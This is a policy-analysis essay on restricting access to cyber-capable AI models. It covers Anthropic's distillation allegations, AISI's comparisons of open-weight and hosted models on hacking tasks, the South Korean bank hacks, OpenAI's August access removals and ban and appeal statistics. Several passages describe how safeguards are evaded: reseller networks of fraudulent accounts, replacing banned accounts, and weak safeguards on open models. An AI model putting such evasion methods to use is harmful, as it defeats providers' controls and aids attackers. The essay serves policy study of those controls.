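Anthropic has since built a larger scheme of this kind by expanding its Cyber Verification Program on 6 October. Organisations apply for one of three tiers of access, which let them do security work that Anthropic's everyday models block. Avis (2026), in *Papers at the Front Door*, a newsletter on AI, reports that Anthropic verifies every applicant, keeps enrolled organisations' data to watch for misuse, and reviews the top tier with the US government. She objects to the combination of identity checks, monitoring and government involvement,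 though she accepts that security tools can do harm in the wrong hands.

| Form of cut-off | What the provider has to know | Targets it misses | Others who lose the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block by region | Where each request comes from | Those with access through another region or a reseller | Harmless users in the region |
| Block by nationality | Every user's citizenship and residence status | Those using an American's account | Nearly all foreign users |
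| Approved organisations only | Who each organisation is and whom it lets in | An insider, or a thief with an insider's login | Everyone off the list |
| Model-wide suspension | Nothing about its users | Nobody, while the model is off | Everyone |

A list suits a model like Mythos 5, which already had few users, all of them vetted. It would be useless for keeping Fable 5 on sale to the public. It also favours organisations large enough to have someone who can deal with Washington, while a freelance researcher or a small hospital has to wait. But for a government worried about a particular kind of user, a list relies on knowledge that somebody has, unlike the nationality rule, which required knowledge that nobody had.

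### Fraudulent accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, yet it says Chinese developers have used Claude heavily. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

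A bigger campaign followed. In a letter to two senators dated 10 June, Anthropic blamed operators linked to Alibaba for nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts and 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. The Wall Street Journal reported these claims, and Avcioglu's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of illicitly accessing Claude AI model* (2026) summarised them. In September, Anthropic published a further report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), on activity it had disrupted up to August. *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the news aggregator ClawBeat, gives second-hand figures of seven accused developers and 151 million exchanges in a single Alibaba campaign.

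These attributions are Anthropic's own. The company says it matched the February activity to each developer with high confidence, in some cases with help from other firms that had seen the same users. None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The accusations were also useful to Anthropic, which asked in its June letter for penalties and tighter limits on access to American computing.

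If the counts are roughly right, a regional block can still let through a great deal of use. The February figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account and the June ones to about 1,150. Someone who can get that much from an account before losing it can accept bans and keep opening new accounts. Anthropic says that resellers supply much of this access, that one of their networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and that a new account replaces each one it bans. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Fable 5 was public for three days before the directive, so a determined customer in a blocked country could have had time to use it.

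The increase between February and June may reflect better detection rather than worse enforcement, since Anthropic had built new detection tools and tightened verification for some types of account. A passport check on every account would make such campaigns harder to run, because the organisers would need thousands of real people or convincing documents. It would do less about a reseller that lies about its customers, since today's controls depend on the cooperation of whoever serves the model. Ansari rates none of the twenty mechanisms in the survey as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

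How much it matters that people get around a cut-off depends on what they want. A rival developer needs millions of answers to train a model, so a provider that finds its accounts after a week still prevents much of the copying. An intruder who wants help with a single flaw in a bank's software may need only 20 answers. Enforcement that works quite well against copying could therefore be almost worthless against break-ins. Extra accounts are useless only if the provider suspends the model for everyone.

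Anthropic can't count the fraudulent accounts it missed, and outsiders can't check its count of those it caught. A more informative measure would be a supervised test in which the provider paid independent testers to try to get access from blocked regions, then published how many succeeded, how long their accounts lasted and how many answers they got before losing access. It could also guess the nationality of a random sample of users from their location and payment details, then check the guesses against their documents. A selective order wouldn't be sensible without document checks if the guesses were wrong for one user in five, but if they were wrong for only one in a thousand, Anthropic would have to explain why it shut everyone out.

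### How far behind the downloadable models are

Even perfect enforcement against hosted accounts does not restrict access to open-weight models. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It compared the hacking ability of two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of older hosted models from American developers. The Chinese models performed about as well as leading hosted models released 4 to 7 months before them. AISI had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

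The range comes from two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or working out how compiled code behaves. AISI gave each model five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, at all four levels of difficulty, including on tasks that usually need an expert. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

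The other kind of test was a simulated attack on a whole network. The main one has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours, AISI estimates. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't at the frontier even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks. The networks also have nobody defending them, so success on one doesn't mean that a model could take over a well-run company.

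The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on the simulated network cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A criminal who loses access to a hosted model would therefore not necessarily pay more for a replacement. AISI also found that the safeguards on both open models did little to hinder its tests.

The 4 to 7 months may not hold in future, because in April 2026 two hosted models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the early version of Mythos, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever recorded. GLM-5.2 matched the hosted models from before those jumps, and AISI says it can't predict from that result whether open models will catch up with the later ones. A later joint test with CAISI, its American counterpart, suggests that they may take longer. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far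 behind the leading American models at writing exploits, and it failed at the hardest levels, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### How long a cut-off can matter

If an open model will match a hosted one some months after the hosted one's release, withdrawing the hosted model can deny people an ability only until then. A cut-off can therefore work for at most that lag minus the model's age at withdrawal. Fable 5 was three days old on 12 June, so nearly the whole lag remained. On AISI's figures, an open equivalent would have arrived between early October 2026 and early January 2027, or later if the spring's jump proves hard to copy. If officials had ordered the same cut-off in November, when the model was five months old, it might have worked for two months or not at all.

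The actual suspension lasted 19 days, about a tenth to a sixth of that lag. It would have delayed a foreign intelligence service by less than three weeks, and only on work the service couldn't do with another model.

The lag also varies by task. For the bug-finding in Amazon's report, it was zero, because on Anthropic's evidence a Chinese model could already do the same. For a difficult chain of exploits, it may be a year. An official deciding whether a cut-off is worthwhile should therefore ask how long an open model will take to do the particular thing that worries the government, which average scores don't measure. The wait can be as short as an afternoon if a rival company hosts a comparable model.

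AISI calls the gap between hosted and open models a preparation time, in which people with access to the best hosted models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A blanket cut-off takes away some of that time. The partners who regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June had lost two weeks of a head start that might have been only four months, while the open models went on improving. A cut-off limited to the suspected targets would have avoided this loss, so when a provider can't find the targets, defenders also lose time to prepare.

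Enforcement may also affect the lag. Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of Chinese developers depends in significant part on what they extract from American models. If so, fraudulent accounts that stay open shorten the lag, and better enforcement against copying would make later cut-offs more effective. AISI measured the lag but not its causes, so its results neither support nor refute this.

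### The attacks on South Korean banks

The attacker behind a series of hacks on South Korean banks depended only partly on anything an American company could switch off. From late September 2026, at least nine banks disclosed attacks or were named as targets in local media, according to *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*, a Reuters story in The Business Times. Shinhan Bank said its breach had exposed the personal information of roughly 25,000 customers. Yegaram Savings Bank reported a breach affecting 40,000 people, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*.

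CrowdStrike, an American security company, reported on 7 October that the attacker had used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that automates the testing of a network's defences and needs an outside language model to work. The main model was DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, according to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026). CrowdStrike also says that the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data. Because Claude Code was running other companies' models, it is somewhat unclear from the press accounts how much of the work Claude did.

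An order barring foreigners from American models might have denied the attacker who targeted Korean banks access to Grok, and possibly Claude, but not to DeepSeek, which did most of the work. No single company could easily have withdrawn DeepSeek. CrowdStrike thinks the attacker probably reached it through a reseller, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*. If that reseller had closed the account, the attacker could have found another reseller or run a downloaded model.

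Having AI at all seems to have mattered a great deal. Punto Informatico's *Hacker usa l'AI per attaccare le banche, ma Claude lo tradisce* reported that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Reuters the attacker had fairly limited skills and probably couldn't have run the campaign without AI. But the files CrowdStrike recovered don't show how much of each break-in the software carried out on its own. The attacker also went after easier targets than a bank's core systems, including a loan-enquiry service for brokers and a mobile system for bank employees. Success there is weak evidence about what an attacker would need against core systems, where a model like Mythos 5 might make a real difference.

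This attribution comes from one vendor, and the part about the person is the least certain. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, and it names no known group. One of its clues was a request for a CV with personal details of a 26-year-old in Guangdong. CrowdStrike thinks these details are probably the attacker's but can't confirm this. The man has denied involvement and says somebody stole his identity, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates*. Logpresso, a Korean security company, later said it had found signs that the suspect belonged to a Chinese group that sells attacks on websites. The police investigation was still open. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor at Korea University, warned against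 blaming China because of a Chinese-language tool, since people anywhere can download one.

The uncertainty about the attacker's identity matters less for the question of capability. CrowdStrike found the model names in the attacker's settings and session files, which were in folders the attacker had left open on the internet. That is better evidence than a guess about nationality. Avis concludes that an identity register of AI users would have done no better at finding the culprit. She is probably right, though a document check might have kept the attacker out of Claude Code.

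The developer of ARTEX stopped distributing it after the attacks, but copies that people have already downloaded still work. Downloaded language models also keep working after their distribution stops. Genians, a South Korean security company, reports several signs that Kimsuky, a hacking group widely linked to North Korea, has used or experimented with models that run on its own machines. This attribution again comes from a single vendor, but if it's correct, no provider can cut off the group's use of those models by closing an account.

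An experiment would give better data on capability. Researchers could recruit people with about the skill that Meyers attributes to the bank attacker, give half of them the hosted model that a government might withdraw and the other half the best open model, and have both groups attack the same simulated network, this time with defenders. If the two groups got equally far, withdrawing the hosted model would not protect anyone from attackers with that level of skill. Researchers would have to repeat the test with experts, who may get more out of a stronger model, and after every major open release.

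Records from real attacks would show whether the result held outside the laboratory. Security companies could report, in a common format, which models each intruder used and whether the intruder changed models after a ban. CrowdStrike's account is unusually detailed because its subject was careless, so a collection of similar accounts would over-represent careless people. Providers could correct some of this bias by publishing what banned users had been doing just before they lost access. Investigators could compare that activity with attacks in the following weeks.

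## How often do legitimate users lose access, and can they get it back?

Checks that let some attackers through also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. The June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off every customer and affected more legitimate users than any other loss of access in 2026. Losses of single accounts are harder to count, because outsiders rarely see them and the provider may not agree that the user was innocent. One well-documented case began around 19 August, when some of OpenAI's vetted cyber users found that their extra access was gone.

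### The August removals

Many members of Trusted Access reported on OpenAI's forum, in the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that the programme's page prompted them to start verification as if they had never applied. One had passed verification on 11 August. Another had access to Daybreak Blue for only one day after the welcome email. Several said OpenAI had given them no warning, and one got an error message when trying to read old chats in Codex.

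OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had ended access for "a limited set of users". It said it had emailed them and they would need to verify again. Five researchers told TechCrunch that they had lost access, according to *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns*, by the market-analysis service SentiSense. OpenAI told one of them that the problem was "an issue on our end". SentiSense concluded that the removals were probably separate from the pause in some model training that OpenAI had announced the same week, though the timing could easily have made them look like part of a crackdown.

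By 20 August, OpenAI had also apologised on its help page, where it wrote that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts. This could mean that a fault wiped out valid approvals, or that the fault had approved people without checking them properly and OpenAI removed them on purpose when it found out. OpenAI didn't say which in either statement. If the approvals were valid, it owed these members their access back; if not, it had good reason to check the members again, though they had still done nothing wrong.

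Some members then failed the new check. The fullest account is *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), by someone who had used the programme for more than a month. Support staff confirmed that a technical issue at OpenAI had caused the loss and told the member to reapply. The member reapplied, and OpenAI replied that either it couldn't verify their identity or their account was ineligible. Support then said that it couldn't restore the old result or change the new one.

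In the main thread, one person wrote that the identity check succeeded but OpenAI's system recorded a failure every time. Another failed three times and then couldn't start a fourth attempt. OpenAI had invited people to reply to its email if they got stuck, and one person who replied was still waiting for an answer when they posted.

These are individual reports, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Members who got back in at the first attempt had little reason to post, and some of those who failed may not have qualified under the rules. But OpenAI confirms the main complaint on its help page, where it tells members who lost access through its own error that reapplying does not guarantee they will get it back. It will judge them under current requirements, which may be stricter than the ones they originally met.

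OpenAI could have restored everyone for a few weeks while it checked them again. If the lost approvals were valid, this would have added very little risk, since the members had been using the same models until the day before. If the fault had let in people whom OpenAI never properly checked, keeping them out was more reasonable. Even then, a person could have reviewed the failed cases as a group, as one forum member asked, to see whether the new check was repeating the same mistake.

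### The route back into Daybreak

Members more often have to reapply for an ordinary reason, such as a cancelled plan or a missing security key. OpenAI tells them to check the notice for the requirement they no longer meet, then fix the problem shown on their eligibility page. If their security setup caused the loss, they also have to repeat identity verification, which they can't start until their settings qualify. OpenAI then reviews the application, but the instructions give no deadline for the review.

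A member who turns off Advanced Account Security for an afternoon may therefore have to show a passport again and wait for a decision, which could be a refusal, even if OpenAI approved them a month earlier.

Support staff can help with technical problems, such as a verification page that won't load, but can't override or explain a failed verification. This works as long as the verification system gives correct results. In August, members were complaining that it didn't, so Support may have been treating errors as final decisions. One member exchanged more than 20 messages with OpenAI's automated support. On its advice, they turned on the extra security and verified again, only to learn that it could neither change their status nor tell them what it was.

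People whom OpenAI accuses of breaking its rules have, at least on paper, a better way to regain access than members who fail an identity check, who can only try again if the system offers another attempt. OpenAI says that it may tell accused users the reasons for an enforcement action, that they can appeal with additional information, and that it will reverse the action if the appeal succeeds. For members who fail the identity check, OpenAI could have a person look at the passport again without revealing anything useful to a forger.

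### Losing the key itself

Someone who loses the second sign-in method for an ordinary OpenAI account can ask Support for help. After a check that can take a few days, OpenAI provides a one-time login by email, but only once per account. Advanced Account Security removes this option because a thief who controlled the owner's email or fooled a support agent could also use it.

A Daybreak member who loses a key should first try any other sign-in method registered to the account. If none is left, they have to use a saved recovery key and wait 48 hours. Members who lose their set of recovery keys, or think somebody else has seen it, can replace the whole set in the account's settings, but they need to notice the problem while they can still sign in. A member with no recovery key left may lose the account for good.

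A member can also keep their account but lose access to Daybreak. Suppose they lose their only hardware key but can still sign in with a passkey on their phone. If they then sensibly delete the lost key from the account, they have no qualifying key left, so OpenAI can withdraw approval. They can probably avoid this by registering a replacement before deleting the lost key, but they have to wait for the replacement to arrive.

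Owning a spare from the start is safer. A discounted pair cost $68 at launch, but the price may have changed since the spring, because OpenAI's help page now mentions preferred pricing without giving an amount.

### Who finds it hardest to get in or back

Some people can't fix the problem at all. OpenAI says it can't approve accounts in regions where Daybreak is unavailable. A researcher there with the right key and a valid passport would still have only the standard safeguards.

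People with an unsupported key can buy another, but they may not learn about the problem in advance. OpenAI tells buyers to look up the exact model in the FIDO Alliance's directory of certified products. But its help page also rules out the two TrustKey models, so someone who checked only the directory might still buy the wrong key. OpenAI shows its prompt to order a discounted YubiKey only to eligible users in the US, the UK and the European Economic Area. Members elsewhere have to find out for themselves whether Yubico's discount covers their country.

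Independent researchers have the hardest time overall. Unlike enterprises, they have no account team at OpenAI to call when something goes wrong. OpenAI says the August error affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, and independent researchers can't avoid that kind of error by applying for Daybreak Red, which OpenAI reserves for organisations.

Losing access may also harm an independent researcher more. If one analyst at a large security firm loses access, a colleague can take over the work. A freelancer who has promised a client a malware report by Friday may have to use a model that refuses many of the questions, or miss the deadline. Organisations are easier to find and to hold to a contract, so OpenAI could justify stricter checks on individuals before they join, but that doesn't explain why individuals should get less help after OpenAI makes a mistake.

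### Why most removals can be wrong

A check can classify nearly everyone correctly and still lead to the removal of mostly innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a programme has 10,000 members, of whom 50 are malicious. The provider runs a check that flags 80% of the malicious members and 2% of the rest, then removes everyone flagged.

The provider removes 40 malicious members and 2% of the 9,950 legitimate members, which is 199 people. Only about one in six of the 239 removals is correct. The check is rarely wrong about a legitimate member, but most removals are still mistakes because legitimate members far outnumber malicious ones.

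Catching more of the malicious members hardly changes the share of removals that are correct. If the check flagged all 50, one removal in five would be correct. If it still caught 80% of them but flagged only 0.2% of legitimate members, two in three would be. The share also falls when fewer members are malicious. With 10 malicious members instead of 50, only about one removal in 26 would be correct, so careful vetting before members join makes later flags less reliable.

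Now suppose the provider lets people appeal. Its reviewers reinstate 90% of the legitimate members who appeal, and also 10% of the malicious ones.

| Who appeals | Legitimate members still removed | Malicious members still removed | Share of remaining removals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 199 | 40 | 17% |
| Everyone | 20 | 36 | 64% |
| A third of the legitimate members and all the malicious ones | 139 | 36 | 21% |

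If everyone appeals, 179 legitimate members regain access, but so do four malicious ones. If most legitimate members give up, far fewer of them regain access, even though the reviewers are just as accurate. People may give up because they don't know what they are supposed to have done or doubt that anyone will read the form.

The reviewers in this example can do better than the original check only if they have evidence it lacked, such as a client's letter authorising a security test. Running the same check again would mostly flag the same people. A system that misread someone's passport once will probably misread it again, so asking members to repeat a possibly faulty verification, as OpenAI did in August, is a poor substitute for an appeal.

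It might still be right to remove all 239 people at first, if the 40 malicious ones could do serious damage in the meantime. It then matters a great deal how quickly the provider readmits the legitimate members. Together they would lose 199 days of access if readmitted after one day, and nearly 4,200 if readmitted after three weeks.

### What developers publish about bans and appeals

Anthropic reports twice a year how many accounts it has banned. The total was 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). It then fell to 690,000 before rising to 1.45 million in the second half of 2025. In the first half of 2026 it was 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many (Anthropic, 2026). The number of appeals for late 2025 comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign site that reproduces Anthropic's figures.

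| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

Most appeals against Anthropic's bans fail. Anthropic overturned about 1,500 bans in the second half of 2024, or 4.2% of the appeals it received, and about 1,700 in the second half of 2025, or 3.3%. In the first half of 2026 it overturned 42,000, or 10.6%. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic may decide an appeal in a later period than the user filed it.

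Anthropic doesn't explain the jump in bans on the page. Growth in fraudulent accounts may account for part of it. Anthropic may also be counting more kinds of ban. In August 2025 it described its enforcement as acting on breaches of its usage policy, but by January 2026 it also listed breaches of its terms of service and regional restrictions. The higher success rate for appeals could mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes, or that its reviewers had become more willing to correct them.

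The figures don't show how many bans were mistaken. If Anthropic reinstates people mainly because it banned them by mistake, the 42,000 overturned bans are a reasonable minimum for early 2026. If the share of bans that were mistaken among users who didn't appeal was the same as the share overturned among those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is almost certainly too high, because somebody running thousands of disposable accounts has no reason to appeal each ban. But honest users who have another chatbot may not appeal either, so the true number could be several times the minimum.

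Anthropic's appeal form is easy enough to find, but the user has to log in with the banned account to reach it. Anthropic promises to reply as soon as it can but gives no deadline. People with individual accounts banned under the usage policy can still log in to download their data.

Organisations may have a harder time. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an unverified account posted in April 2026, a customer wrote that its administrators couldn't see its usage or bills because Anthropic had banned their email addresses. The customer said it had tried several ways of contacting the company and got no reply. It wondered whether conversations about fertiliser or satellites had caused the ban, and said it couldn't avoid repeating a mistake that nobody had identified. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the ban, but it didn't share one, so the customer couldn't respond to the accusation.

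OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts government requests for user data and reports of child sexual exploitation (126,597 in the first half of 2026), but gives no totals for bans, appeals or reinstatements. OpenAI also appears not to have published how many members it removed in August, or how many of them got their access back.

Both companies publish further data under the EU's Digital Services Act. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers EU users of ChatGPT and several smaller services throughout 2025. According to the letter, OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions and can record several actions over a single piece of content, so the number of suspensions would overstate how many people lost access. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of Claude.ai, from May to December 2025. Because their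 coverage differs, comparing the reports would show little about which company makes more mistakes, and neither covers the events of 2026.

A provider could measure its own mistakes by taking a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed, and having staff who weren't involved in the original decisions review them. If 20 out of 1,000 turned out to be wrong, that would suggest roughly 230,000 mistaken bans among Anthropic's 11.4 million. Reviewing 1,000 cases would take far less work than handling the 398,000 appeals Anthropic has already received. Programmes such as Trusted Access would need a separate sample, because throwaway accounts would dominate an overall average and hide how often bans on the programmes' verified members are mistaken.
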